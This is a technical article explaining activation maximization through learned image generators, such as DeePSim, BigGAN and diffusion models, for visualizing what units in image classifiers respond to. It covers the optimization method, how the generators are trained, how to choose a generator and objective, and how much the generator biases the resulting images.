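# Visualizing what image-recognition units respond to with learned image generators

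## Activation maximization and why a generator is added

Activation maximization is a technique for studying individual elements of a trained neural network. A researcher picks an element, uses a computer to search for an image that makes it respond as strongly as possible, and inspects that image for clues to what the element detects. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the technique, opens with a precedent from neuroscience. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat many images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations.

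On modern networks, the plain version of the search tends to produce images that look like noise. Since 2016, researchers have often run the search through a second network, an image generator trained on photographs, so that the results look like pictures. These pictures are harder to interpret in one respect, because some of what they show may come from the generator.

### Searching pixel by pixel

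An image-recognition network is a stack of layers, each containing many units. Each unit combines numbers from the layer below (or, in the first layer, the image's pixel values) and outputs a single number, called its activation. CaffeNet, the network used in many of the early experiments, has eight layers. The last layer has 1,000 output units, one for each category in ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. The output unit for "bell pepper" should have a high activation when the image shows a bell pepper. The units in the earlier layers, called hidden units, have no labels, so researchers have to examine them to learn what they detect.

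The network under study is the target network, and $a(x)$ stands for the activation of the chosen unit when the image $x$ is the input. Activation maximization looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x a(x),$$

the image with the highest activation of all. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method and gave it its name. Their search starts from random pixel values. Backpropagation, the procedure that normally computes how each weight in a network affects its errors, here computes how each pixel affects $a(x)$. The image then takes a small step of size $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the activation, and the loop repeats:

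$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

The method is gradient ascent on the image's pixels, with the network's weights held fixed. After every step, Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image to the average overall magnitude of their training images, because otherwise the search could raise the activation just by multiplying all the pixel values by a large number. They used small networks trained on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images 12 pixels wide. To their surprise, most of nine random starting points led to roughly the same pattern for a given unit. Many of the patterns were interpretable.

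That did not carry over to larger networks. In the 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues run the plain search on CaffeNet's bell pepper unit and get fine-grained noise that CaffeNet classifies as a bell pepper, though no person would see one in it. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) had called such results fooling images in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. In one experiment, they started the search from the average of the ImageNet photographs plus a little noise and ran it until the network's confidence in the chosen category reached 99.99%. The resulting images were mostly unrecognizable.

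The 2014 paper's main hypothesis is that this happens because training a classifier fits $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label given an image, but not $p(x)$, how likely an image is to occur. Fitting $p(y \mid x)$ amounts to drawing boundaries between categories. The region on the "bell pepper" side of the boundaries can therefore be far larger than the region that photographs of peppers occupy, and gradient ascent can end deep inside it, far from any photograph. *Feature Visualization* (2017) adds that some of the noise comes from layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring ones, which put a checkerboard pattern into the gradient, though it says that nobody fully understands the noise.

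Retraining a network on fooling images did not reliably stop it from being fooled. Nguyen and colleagues added fooling images to a digit classifier's training set as a separate category, retrained it, and made new fooling images. After 15 rounds of this, new fooling images still reached 99.99% confidence. Retraining did help an ImageNet classifier. After one round, its median confidence for images from an evolutionary search, which mutates images and keeps the best, fell from 88.1% to 11.7%.

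Fooling images still carry information about what a unit responds to, although a person can seldom work out what it is by looking at them. Some of the evolved images contain recognizable fragments of their category, such as red stitching on white for "baseball" or orange on blue for "starfish". In many images with a repeated motif, erasing some of the copies slightly lowered the network's confidence.

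### Penalties written by hand

The first remedy was to subtract a penalty $R(x)$ from the objective, so that the search maximizes $a(x) - R(x)$, where $R(x)$ is larger for images that look less natural. Total variation, which Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced to this work in 2015, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, and penalizing it smooths the image. Other remedies change the image during the search. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several, including a slight blur at each step. Jitter shifts the image a few pixels at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive the shift build up. Anything other than the unit itself that makes the search more likely to produce some images than others is a prior, and these remedies are hand-made priors.

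Hand-made priors helped, within limits. Blurring removes edges along with noise. According to the 2019 survey, these priors mostly repair local statistics such as colour and smoothness, so an image for "bell pepper" may show several scattered pieces of pepper instead of one whole pepper. The network may never have learned the overall shape of a pepper, or the scattered pieces could equally be a side effect of changing pixels one by one, since adding another shiny green patch easily raises the activation.

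*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the hand-made methods fail on large classifiers such as ResNet50V2 and vision transformers, where the noise returns. Its solution, which also uses no generator, describes the image as a sum of waves, holds the strength of each wave at its average over real photographs, and lets the search change only how the waves line up. A generator is therefore only one way to reduce the noise, and a rather elaborate one.

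### Searching through a generator

The 2014 paper had already identified a model of $p(x)$ as the missing component, but noted that generative models at the time could not handle images as large and varied as ImageNet's. Generative models could handle such images by 2016, when *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) introduced deep generator network activation maximization (DGN-AM), which places a generator in front of the target network.

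A generator $G$ is a trained network that turns a list of numbers, the code $z$, into an image $G(z)$. The search now looks for a code instead of an image:

$$z^* = \arg\max_z a(G(z)).$$

The weights of both networks stay frozen. Suppose the chosen unit is CaffeNet's output unit for "candle". The search starts from some code $z$. In the forward pass, the generator turns $z$ into an image $x = G(z)$, the target network processes $x$, and the program reads off the candle unit's activation. In the backward pass, backpropagation first works from the candle unit back to the image, and yields the effect of each pixel value on the activation. In the pixel search it would stop there. Here it continues through the generator to the code, and the chain rule joins the two stretches:

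$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial z_j} = \sum_i \frac{\partial a}{\partial x_i} \, \frac{\partial x_i}{\partial z_j}.$$

The index $i$ runs over the pixel values and $j$ over the entries of the code. The first factor comes from the target network and the second from the generator. Each entry of the code moves slightly in the direction that raises the activation, the generator produces a new image, and the process repeats.

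The sum over pixels explains much of the improvement. Nudging one entry of the code changes many pixels together, in a pattern fixed by the generator, and the sum measures how well that pattern agrees with the change that would raise the activation. Fine speckle in the pixel gradient mostly cancels, because no entry of the code produces matching speckle. In matrix form, if $J$ is the table of all the derivatives $\partial x_i / \partial z_j$, one small step changes the image by approximately

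$$\Delta x \approx \epsilon \, J J^{\top} \frac{\partial a}{\partial x}.$$

The plain search would have changed the image by $\epsilon \, \partial a / \partial x$. The factor $J J^{\top}$ removes any part of the pixel gradient that the generator cannot express.

Using a generator also makes the search much smaller. The main generator in the 2016 experiments takes a code of 4,096 numbers, while a colour image at CaffeNet's input size of 227 by 227 pixels has 154,587. A generator cannot produce most images. The set of images it can produce is its range, and the best image in the range can never activate the unit more than the best image overall. Researchers who use a generator give up some activation to get a picture they can read.

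### Three kinds of generator

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random codes into images. The discriminator receives both generated images and real photographs, and outputs the probability that each is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell the two apart and the generator to make the discriminator err. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) compares the generator to a counterfeiter and the discriminator to the police. Activation maximization needs only the generator after training.

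An autoencoder also consists of two networks, an encoder that compresses an image into a code and a decoder that rebuilds the image from the code. Training adjusts both until the rebuilt image is close to the original. The decoder can then work alone as a generator. The generators in the 2016 experiments are similar. Dosovitskiy and Brox used the layers of an existing classifier as a fixed encoder and trained a decoder to rebuild photographs from its output, with a discriminator to keep the results realistic.

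A diffusion model makes an image in many small steps. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) describes a forward process that adds noise to a training image until no trace of it remains, and a reverse process, learned by a network, that gradually removes the noise. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and runs the reverse process. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, contrast this with generators that map noise to an image in one step. The gradual method is slower, but it makes it possible to steer the image while it forms. Lu (2026), in *Generative Models*, calls diffusion models the driving force behind today's best generators.

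### The lawn mower and the grass

A simpler method is to run a large collection of photographs through the target network and keep the few, often nine, that activate the unit most. Nguyen and colleagues gave three reasons in 2016 for synthesizing images instead. First, the photographs must be similar to the network's training images, which an outsider may not know. Second, even a large collection may lack the most informative images, because the space of possible images is vast. Third, a photograph can include things the unit doesn't respond to.

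Their example for the last point is a unit that responds strongly to a photograph of a lawn mower on grass. The photograph doesn't show whether the unit responds to the mower, the grass, or only the two together. More photographs may not help if mowers usually stand on lawns. But if a search that starts from scratch produces an image containing grass, they argue, we can be more confident that the unit has learned to respond to grass as well. Their synthesized image for the lawn mower unit did contain grass.

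*Feature Visualization* notes that photographs still have one advantage over synthesized images, because they show the full range of a unit's activation, from weak to strong, whereas a search generally returns a single extreme case. But the article favors synthesis for separating what drives a unit from what merely accompanies its activation.

That argument is sound for a search over raw pixels with no prior, where grass appears only if it raises the activation. Adding a generator makes the image readable but weakens the inference that made synthesis attractive, because grass can now appear for another reason. The photographs used to train the generator presumably show mowers mostly on lawns, so the codes that draw a mower may also draw a lawn. Maximizing $a(G(z))$ does not penalize grass that leaves the activation unchanged. The grass may therefore reflect the unit's response, the generator's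 training, or both, and we cannot tell which from the picture alone.

Users of the method have known from the start that its images may show what the prior prefers rather than what the units prefer. The 2016 paper devotes a section to this question, and the 2019 survey warns that a more powerful prior may raise the risk of misleading pictures. Fel and colleagues call it impossible to separate the two contributions. That seems too strong, since researchers can also test a network on images the generator didn't make. In an example from the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, researchers searched for images that would make a captioning network produce "A bird is sitting on a branch". The search returned branches and trees with no bird. The generator might merely have been bad at drawing birds, so the researchers used an image editor to remove the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch.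 The network's caption still mentioned a bird. The equivalent test for the lawn mower unit would use a photograph of a mower with the lawn painted out.

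## Choosing a generator

The choice of generator partly determines what appears in a synthesized image, such as whether there is grass under a lawn mower. Generators differ in what their codes describe, which photographs they learned from, and which images they can produce. Training a new generator takes a lot of computation, so most researchers use a published one.

### The families in use

The feature-inverting decoders that DGN-AM uses come from *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2016). Researchers call them DeePSim generators, after the "deep perceptual similarity metrics" used to train them.

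BigGAN is a class-conditional GAN. During training, its generator receives a category label along with random numbers and learns to generate images of that category. StyleGAN, best known for photorealistic faces, usually takes only random numbers as input.

A pixel diffusion model removes noise from the image itself. A latent diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, removes noise from a much smaller compressed version of the image, which a decoder then expands into pixels. Stable Diffusion also takes as input a text embedding, numbers that a text encoder computes from a written prompt.

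| Generator | Code | Training images | Draws easily | Draws badly | Cost of one gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeePSim | 4,096 numbers, standing in for a classifier's features | ImageNet | Textures, colours, odd arrangements of parts | Whole photorealistic objects, faces | One pass forward and one back through a 12-layer decoder |
| BigGAN | 256 numbers, for category and random variation | ImageNet with its labels | Single, centred, photorealistic objects | Images with no object | One pass each way through a more complex network |
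| StyleGAN | 512 numbers | Usually one subject, such as faces | That subject, in fine detail | Anything else | One pass each way |
| Pixel diffusion | The starting noise: 196,608 numbers for a colour image 256 pixels wide and high | Often ImageNet | Varied, realistic photographs | Images unlike the training photographs | One pass each way for every denoising step |
| Latent diffusion (Stable Diffusion) | The starting noise (16,384 numbers for an image 512 pixels wide and high) or the text embedding | Captioned images from the web | Most things a short prompt can describe | Patterns that are hard to put into words, if the search runs over text | One pass each way for every step, plus the decoder |

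Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, used DeePSim and BigGAN side by side to find images for neurons in the visual cortex of macaques. They say that most DeePSim images lack whole objects, while BigGAN does not easily produce an image without one.

The compute needed for a gradient depends more on the length of the generator's computation than on the length of the code, because one backward pass yields the derivatives for all the code's entries. A diffusion model runs its network once per denoising step, so the exact gradient for a 50-step image requires backpropagating through the network 50 times. Newer methods handle this in different ways. *DEXTER* (2025) keeps Stable Diffusion frozen and searches over its text input. Vis-Lens, the system in Zhao and Wang's *Structured Visual Landscape* (2026), avoids a separate search for each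 image. It combines a diffusion model with an autoencoder, and uses the activations of the units under study to organize the autoencoder's codes during training. A user can then edit a code directly to get an image that strongly activates the units.

GANs and DeePSim generators also differ in which codes are valid. A GAN is trained on codes drawn at random from a known distribution, so a new code drawn from it should give a sensible image. Nguyen and colleagues call the DeePSim generators close to generative models but not true ones, because their training does not specify such a distribution. A random list of 4,096 numbers may not correspond to any photograph, so the search has to stay near values that photographs produce.

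### Training a DeePSim generator

Training uses four networks. The encoder $E$ is CaffeNet (a minor variant of AlexNet) cut off after a chosen layer, usually fc6. This is the first of CaffeNet's three fully connected layers, and each of its units receives input from the whole image. The encoder turns a photograph $x$ into a code $z = E(x)$, and the generator $G$ turns the code back into an image. The comparator $C$ is CaffeNet up to pool5, the pooled output of its fifth layer, and computes features of the original and the rebuilt image. The discriminator $D$ outputs the probability that an image is real, as in a GAN. Training updates only the generator and discriminator.

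For each photograph, training adjusts the generator to lower

$$L_G = \lambda_{\text{img}} \lVert G(z) - x \rVert^2 + \lambda_{\text{feat}} \lVert C(G(z)) - C(x) \rVert^2 - \lambda_{\text{adv}} \log D(G(z)),$$

where the three $\lambda$s are fixed weights. Meanwhile, it adjusts the discriminator to lower

$$L_D = -\log D(x) - \log\bigl(1 - D(G(z))\bigr).$$

The pixel loss, with weight $\lambda_{\text{img}}$, compares the two images pixel by pixel. Used alone, it produces blurry images because the fc6 features do not record exactly where each fine detail lies, so the output with the lowest expected error is an average over all the likely positions. In Dosovitskiy and Brox's example of black and white zebra stripes, a uniform grey image has half the Euclidean error of a copy shifted by one stripe width, although the shifted copy looks far more like the original.

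The feature loss, with weight $\lambda_{\text{feat}}$, compares the comparator's features instead. These change little when a detail moves slightly but a lot when sharp edges or textures disappear, so blur raises this loss. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) later supported measuring similarity this way. It compared several measures with people's judgments of which images look alike, and features from deep networks matched those judgments much better than traditional measures did, whether or not the networks had learned from labels. But many unnatural images share their features with any given photograph, so the feature loss isn't enough on its own either.

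The adversarial loss, with weight $\lambda_{\text{adv}}$, provides that help. It is high when the discriminator recognizes an image as generated. The discriminator also receives the code, so it can check whether the image matches it. Dosovitskiy and Brox paused the discriminator's training whenever its loss fell too far below the generator's. They trained for 500,000 to a million steps, with 64 images per step.

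They also removed each loss in turn. Without the feature loss, the images were sharp but did not show the objects in the original photographs, because any natural-looking image that roughly matched the blur satisfied the remaining losses. Without the adversarial loss, the images were very noisy. Removing the pixel loss did the least damage. The method still worked well, but the images had some artifacts at the borders and training was less stable.

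Training a generator on all three losses makes its reconstructions less accurate in pixels but more accurate in features. On a scale where 100% is the error of a randomly chosen photograph, a generator trained on the pixel loss alone rebuilt images from fc6 with a pixel error of 46% and a feature error of 79%. With all three losses, the pixel error was 55% and the feature error was 48%. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, later compared feature losses at pool5, at fc6 and at both. Matching pool5 gave the best-looking images, and they suggest that matching fc6 favors agreement in abstract content over low-level detail.

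### Which layer to invert

An encoder can stop at any layer, and each choice gives a different generator. In the DGN-AM paper, Nguyen and colleagues compared generators that invert layers 3, 5, 6 and 7 of CaffeNet, which was also the target network. They tried random search settings for each generator and kept those that gave the best-looking images. Codes from the convolutional layers, 3 and 5, typically produced repeated fragments. Codes from the fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7, produced much more coherent images. The fc6 generator's images looked best, and it became the default.

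Generators that take fc6 codes work better for activation maximization than those that take codes from earlier layers, even though earlier layers keep more detail and allow better reconstructions. Dosovitskiy and Brox measured a pixel error of 43% when rebuilding photographs from layer 5, against 55% from fc6. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a reconstruction starts from a code computed from a real photograph, whose entries are already consistent with each other. Activation maximization has to compose the code from scratch. Each entry of a convolutional code describes one small patch, so the search adjusts the patches separately, and nothing determines whether the image should contain one robin or four. An fc6 code can represent the number, size and position of objects, and the generator can produce all the pixels to match.

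Their other explanation is that convolutional codes are much longer and therefore harder to optimize. Both explanations could be true, and the comparison does not separate them. Length looks like the weaker explanation for layer 5, because its pooled code has 9,216 numbers, little more than twice as many as the fc6 code. The layer 3 code is about sixteen times as long as the fc6 code, so length may matter more there.

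The ranking also depends on judging the images by eye. *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) instead scored generators by how strongly their images activated units. Its search method, designed for neuroscience experiments, needs no gradients because it uses a genetic algorithm to recombine and mutate the codes that have scored best. Several DeePSim generators trained on different layers performed equally well on units throughout a classifier. The choice of layer therefore seems to affect how readable the images are more than how strongly they activate a unit. Nguyen and colleagues had likewise found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognizable its image was.

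### Other data and other architectures

Training a new DeePSim generator for every target network would take a lot of computation, so Nguyen and colleagues tested how well the fc6 generator, trained on ImageNet with CaffeNet's features, worked for other target networks.

A generator trained on ImageNet can also work well for a network trained on different photographs. "Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks" applied one to an AlexNet trained to sort the 2.5 million images of the MIT Places dataset into 205 kinds of scene. The generated images were convincing, even though ImageNet mostly shows objects and Places shows scenes.

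The images were recognizable but less sharp for a network that recognizes 101 human activities, such as sports, from video frames. The authors suggest this may be because the network was a heavily modified CaffeNet, or because its training videos showed people performing actions, which are not the focus of ImageNet. Both differences were present at once, so the experiment doesn't show which was responsible.

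Another test kept ImageNet as the training data and changed only the target network's architecture. Image quality was best for CaffeNet, lower for the 22-layer GoogLeNet, and lowest for the 50-layer ResNet-50, whose design differs most from CaffeNet's. The generator may work better for networks built like its encoder. Depth may also reduce image quality, since gradients can degrade as they pass back through many layers.

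Xiao and Kreiman's search avoids that second problem because it uses no gradients. They took 100 units from each of four layers in five networks, including ResNets with 152 and 269 layers. In every layer except the early layers of Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2, the optimized images activated the units more strongly than the best of over 1.4 million ImageNet photographs. So the fc6 generator can produce images that strongly activate units in very deep networks with other designs. This is consistent with gradients being part of the trouble with ResNet-50 but does not confirm it, because an image can activate a unit strongly and still be hard to recognize.

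### Shared features and shared labels

In the standard DGN-AM setup, CaffeNet is the encoder, the comparator and the target. This makes the method partly circular. An output unit of CaffeNet sees an image only through its fc6 features, so its activation can be written as $a(x) = h(E(x))$, where $h$ stands for the layers above fc6. If the generator rebuilds images well, encoding its output gives back roughly the same code, $E(G(z)) \approx z$, and therefore

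$$a(G(z)) = h(E(G(z))) \approx h(z).$$

To the extent that this holds, the search depends only on the top layers of CaffeNet, and the generator then draws an image from the code the search finds. Two images with identical fc6 features activate every output unit equally, so the details that differ between them are not evidence of what a unit responds to, whichever image the generator draws.

The approximation is rough, with a feature error of 48%, although images changed little when Dosovitskiy and Brox encoded and rebuilt them several times. A search may also find codes unlike those of photographs, and the generator was not trained on such codes.

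Circularity also complicates comparisons between networks. ResNet-50 classifies ImageNet more accurately than CaffeNet, so the poorer images generated for it are weak evidence that it has learned less about what objects look like. The images may be poorer only because CaffeNet's features are poorly suited to describing what ResNet-50 responds to.

Some evidence suggests that the images depend on the target network and not only on the generator's encoder. Nguyen and colleagues trained two CaffeNets on 10% and 25% of ImageNet. These networks memorized their training images and reached only 20.2% and 31.5% accuracy on new ones, compared with 57.4% for a network trained on the full set. The same generator produced recognizable but worse images for them, so the target network did affect image quality. However, both networks still shared the encoder's architecture and some of its training images.

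BigGAN learned from the same 1,000 categories as ImageNet classifiers, and part of its code selects among them. Suppose that a classifier's "candle" unit responds only to a small flame against a dark background. A search that moves this part of the code toward "candle" produces the flame along with a wick, wax and perhaps a candlestick. These extra details come from BigGAN's label, but they can make it seem that the unit has learned what a whole candle is. Text-to-image models raise a similar problem, since the word "candle" in a prompt brings in everything that usually accompanies candles in captioned pictures.

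Vis-Lens ties the generator even more directly to the target, because the activations of the units under study shape its codes. Zhao and Wang report that it produces more realistic images and controls activation better than a recent competing method. We can't tell from either result which parts of an image the units need.

Training the generator on different data or with different networks reduces the overlap. Xiao and Kreiman trained a DeePSim generator on Places, using the features of a scene classifier, and it worked about as well as the usual generator on ImageNet-trained CaffeNet. Dosovitskiy and Brox replaced the comparator with a network trained on unlabelled video to give frames from the same video similar features. For images reconstructed from fc6, pixel error fell from 55% to 51%, but feature error rose from 48% to 57%. They also trained an autoencoder with this comparator and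 no pretrained encoder, so no stage of training used labels, and its images looked similar to those of their other autoencoders.

### Wide range or realistic output

Wang and Ponce tested the range of images each generator can produce by having both reproduce random photographs. DeePSim came much closer, while BigGAN tended to produce something object-like whatever the photograph showed. Wang and Ponce caution that the generators differ in architecture, training objective and features, so the result cannot be attributed to any one of these.

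DeePSim has a wide range, but Nguyen and colleagues found that it drew the faces of people and animals poorly. The *Plug & Play* experiments, which used a closely related generator to illustrate captions, often failed on "people" and "giraffe", neither of which is an ImageNet category. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) argues against using generators at all, on the grounds that they limit researchers to a few architectures and training objectives. That is a fair complaint about the generator, but the transfer tests show that the target network can vary a good deal.

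The choice depends on which mistake would do more harm. Suppose a hidden unit responds to a curved orange edge. DeePSim can draw the edge in a smear of colour, which is hard to name but close to what activates the unit. BigGAN has to draw an object with such an edge, perhaps a goldfish, and the viewer may conclude that the unit detects fish. When nobody knows what a unit responds to, it is safer to start with a generator that can produce a wide range of images. A realistic generator is more useful for questions about whole objects, such as which of two similar dog breeds activates a unit more, because smears of fur would not answer them.

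## Gradient ascent on the generator's code

DGN-AM uses ordinary gradient ascent, with two simple restraints on the code, to find a code of 4,096 numbers that a DeePSim generator can turn into a sensible image. The generator's training doesn't specify which codes produce sensible images.

### The procedure

Nguyen and colleagues state the objective as

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \bigl( a(G(z)) - \lambda \lVert z \rVert \bigr), \qquad \lambda = 0.005,$$

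where $\lVert z \rVert$ is the length of the code vector. Between two codes that activate the unit equally, the penalty favors the smaller one. The search goes as follows:

1. Choose a unit and fill the code with random values.
2. Run the code through the generator, and run the resulting image through the target network to get the unit's activation.
3. Backpropagate from the unit through both networks to get the derivative of the activation with respect to each entry of the code.
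4. Shrink every entry by 0.5% (the decay), then add the step size times the derivative.
5. Clip the code: set any negative entry to 0, and lower any entry above its upper bound to that bound.
6. Return to step 2, and stop when the activation reaches a chosen threshold or after a chosen number of steps. The generator's image for the last code is the result.

For entry $j$ of the code, steps 4 and 5 amount to

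$$z_j \leftarrow \min\Bigl(3\sigma_j,\; \max\Bigl(0,\; (1-\lambda)\, z_j + \epsilon\, \frac{\partial a(G(z))}{\partial z_j}\Bigr)\Bigr).$$

Here $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of that entry across the encoder's outputs for a set of real photographs. The lower bound is 0 because fc6 replaces negative values with zero, so no photograph produces a negative entry.

Suppose an entry is 2.0, its derivative is 0.5 and the step size is 1. Decay lowers the entry to 1.99, and the gradient raises it to 2.49. If the entry's standard deviation is 0.8, its upper bound is 2.4, so clipping sets it to 2.4. The next step would take it to 2.888 if the derivative stayed the same, and clipping would bring it back to 2.4.

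Without clipping, this entry would keep growing until decay cancelled the gradient, at $0.5 / 0.005 = 100$, more than forty times the bound. Clipping therefore does most of the work of keeping the important entries within the range of real photographs. Nguyen and colleagues report that it substantially improved the images. Decay seems to matter less. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, reproduced DGN-AM without it and got qualitatively the same results. (Their version of the update rule shrinks each entry in proportion to its size, as in step 4. Strictly, that corresponds to a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert z \rVert^2$ and not to the plain length in the objective above.)

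Decay most clearly affects entries that don't influence the unit's activation. An entry whose derivative is zero loses about 63% of its value over 200 steps, so leftovers from the random starting code fade. This removes some content that doesn't contribute to the activation, but it doesn't remove a lawn that the generator produces from the same entries as the mower.

Clipping treats each entry of the code separately, so a code can stay within all 4,096 bounds and still combine values that never occur together in a photograph. Nguyen and colleagues call clipping a primitive prior and planned to replace it with a learned one. A reviewer for NIPS 2016, which published the paper, called clipping heuristic and asked why they had not used another kind of decoder from Dosovitskiy and Brox's work, one whose training specifies a distribution of codes.

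### Which number to maximize

For a class unit, there are three candidates for $a$. The unit's raw output is its logit, $l_c$ for class $c$. The softmax function turns the logits of all 1,000 classes into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$s_c = \frac{e^{l_c}}{\sum_k e^{l_k}}.$$

A search can maximize the logit $l_c$, the probability $s_c$ or its logarithm $\log s_c$. The gradient of the logit is simply $\partial l_c / \partial z$. The other two are

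$$\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial z} = s_c \Bigl( \frac{\partial l_c}{\partial z} - \sum_k s_k \frac{\partial l_k}{\partial z} \Bigr), \qquad \frac{\partial \log s_c}{\partial z} = \frac{\partial l_c}{\partial z} - \sum_k s_k \frac{\partial l_k}{\partial z}.$$

The softmax and log-softmax gradients differ only in the factor $s_c$, which can stall a search when it is small. If the starting image gives every class about the same probability, $s_c$ is about 0.001, and the softmax gradient is about a thousand times smaller than the log-softmax gradient. Earlier researchers had found that softmax gave worse images than logits. Nguyen and colleagues suggest in the *Plug & Play* paper that this small factor, rather than the influence of the other classes, may have been responsible.

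A different weakness of the logit is that it ignores the other classes. The hartebeest and the impala are similar-looking antelopes. Nguyen and colleagues point out in their 2019 survey that an image that maximizes the hartebeest logit is likely to activate the impala unit strongly too, perhaps even more strongly. The image may then show nothing distinctive of hartebeests.

A class's log-softmax increases only when its logit rises relative to those of competing classes. Suppose the classifier gives impala and hartebeest a probability of one half each, and the objective is impala's log-softmax. A patch of tan fur that raises both logits equally would leave the objective unchanged, because the log-sum-exp term would rise as much as the impala logit. Longer horns that raise only the impala logit would increase the objective half as fast as they increase the logit.

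The original DGN-AM experiments mostly maximized logits. The synthesized impalas still had longer horns and yellower coats than the hartebeests, as in the photographs that most activated the two units. The images for Indian and African elephants were almost indistinguishable, but so were the corresponding photographs. Nguyen and colleagues then maximized the softmax probability for such pairs. They report distinctive patterns for the two elephants but did not publish the images, and they left interpreting the patterns to future work.

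The *Plug & Play* paper and the survey both recommend log-softmax, partly because it follows from treating the search as drawing samples from a probability distribution. An image made with the logit shows what raises one unit's activation, while an image made with log-softmax shows what separates one class from 999 others and may include content that is there only because it lowers a competitor's logit. Log-softmax also gives the search a natural stopping point, because its gradient fades as $s_c$ approaches 1, whereas a logit search can keep adding evidence long after the classifier is certain. The logit is the more direct choice for finding out what a single unit responds to, provided that the researcher also checks which other units the image activates.

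### Hidden units

Hidden units were a harder test for DGN-AM because many respond to small patterns or parts of objects, while the generator was trained to produce whole photographs. Nguyen and colleagues synthesized images for units in all eight layers of CaffeNet and compared them with images from their earlier method, which started from averages of photographs and used a total variation penalty. The two methods often produced images of the same feature for a given unit, which is useful evidence because the older method had no generator. DGN-AM's colours and textures were more realistic.

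The generator drew faces poorly, which affected the images for several units in layers 4, 5 and 6. A distorted face in a DGN-AM image is therefore weak evidence that a unit responds to distorted faces.

A unit in an early layer receives input from only a small patch of the image. Pixels outside the patch cannot affect its activation, so their part of the gradient is zero, and whatever appears there comes from the generator. The paper therefore shows only the patch that each unit receives. The generator can still add structure within that patch, but the unit could have responded to it.

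Nguyen and colleagues also examined the AlexNet trained to recognize scenes. Zhou and colleagues had already studied its hidden units with real photographs. They slid a patch over each photograph to cover one area at a time, recorded where this lowered the activation, and asked people to label those areas. For the layer 5 units that Nguyen and colleagues compared, the synthesized images led to the same conclusions as the photographs. DGN-AM also produced recognizable water towers and fountains for two units in that layer, although the network had learned only to name scenes.

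People had labelled one unit as a detector of television screens, and DGN-AM's images for it also showed people on the screens. Nguyen and colleagues took this as additional information about the unit. But the people could have come from the generator, like the grass under the lawn mower. Comparing the unit's responses to a photograph of a television with and without people on the screen would help to test this.

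Results were least clear in the fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7, where the images seemed to blend several objects. The NIPS reviewer who questioned clipping also found the images for intermediate layers as hard to interpret as those from the older method, and saw no evidence of progress there. The reviewer called this judgment very subjective, and the authors' own comparison was subjective too.

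Images made at different stages of the target network's training give firmer evidence about what a unit contributes, because the generator stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues saved a copy of CaffeNet every 10,000 training steps and ran DGN-AM on each. Images for the output unit "swimming trunks" showed people against a blue ocean early in training, but by around 300,000 steps they showed the clothing itself. The generator could draw both, so the change must have come from CaffeNet.

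### Two units at once

Nguyen and colleagues also searched for images that activate two units. Adding the two activations together often failed, because one unit dominated. If the bell pepper unit is easier to activate than the candle unit, the search can raise the sum fastest by drawing only a pepper. They therefore added a penalty on the difference between the activations $a_1$ and $a_2$:

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \bigl( a_1 + a_2 - \lambda \lVert z \rVert - \gamma \lvert a_1 - a_2 \rvert \bigr).$$

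The weight $\gamma$ controls how strongly the search favors balance. Suppose that one image activates the units at 30 and 10, and another at 20 and 18. The plain sum favors the first image, 40 to 38. With $\gamma = 1$, the scores are 20 and 36, and the balanced image wins. In general, when $\gamma = 1$,

$$a_1 + a_2 - \lvert a_1 - a_2 \rvert = 2\min(a_1, a_2),$$

so the search gains only by raising the weaker activation. With a smaller $\gamma$, raising the stronger one still helps a little. With a larger one, it lowers the score.

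Some of the results merged two objects. The units for "goldfish" and "brambling", a kind of finch, produced a red brambling, and "gazelle" with "brambling" produced a bird with horns. Others placed both objects in one scene, such as a brambling on a dining table. Other pairs seemed to reveal a new kind of image that one of the units responds to. "American lobster" with "candle" produced an image of people eating a lobster from a plate, and "prison" with "candle" produced a prison at night.

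These images are good sources of hypotheses, but they are harder to interpret than images for one unit. The people at the table might activate the lobster unit, the candle unit or neither. Covering the people and recording both activations would help show which.

### Choosing the settings by eye

DGN-AM needs values for the decay, the step size and the number of steps. Nguyen and colleagues defended choosing these values by how good the images looked, arguing that the true goal of activation maximization is to produce images people can interpret. But they had found no correlation between activation and how recognizable the images were.

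Another NIPS reviewer, who supported the paper, saw a problem with these statements. People use activation maximization because it is supposed to find what activates a unit most. The reviewer asked why more recognizable images should count as better understanding if recognizability is unrelated to activation. Older methods with fewer constraints might even produce higher activations, and the reviewer noted that the authors had not answered a question about this. The reviewer also doubted that knowing only the strongest stimulus helps much in understanding a neuron. In a study of grasshopper hearing by Machens and colleagues, the sounds that activated a neuron most were completely unlike those in the animal's natural environment.

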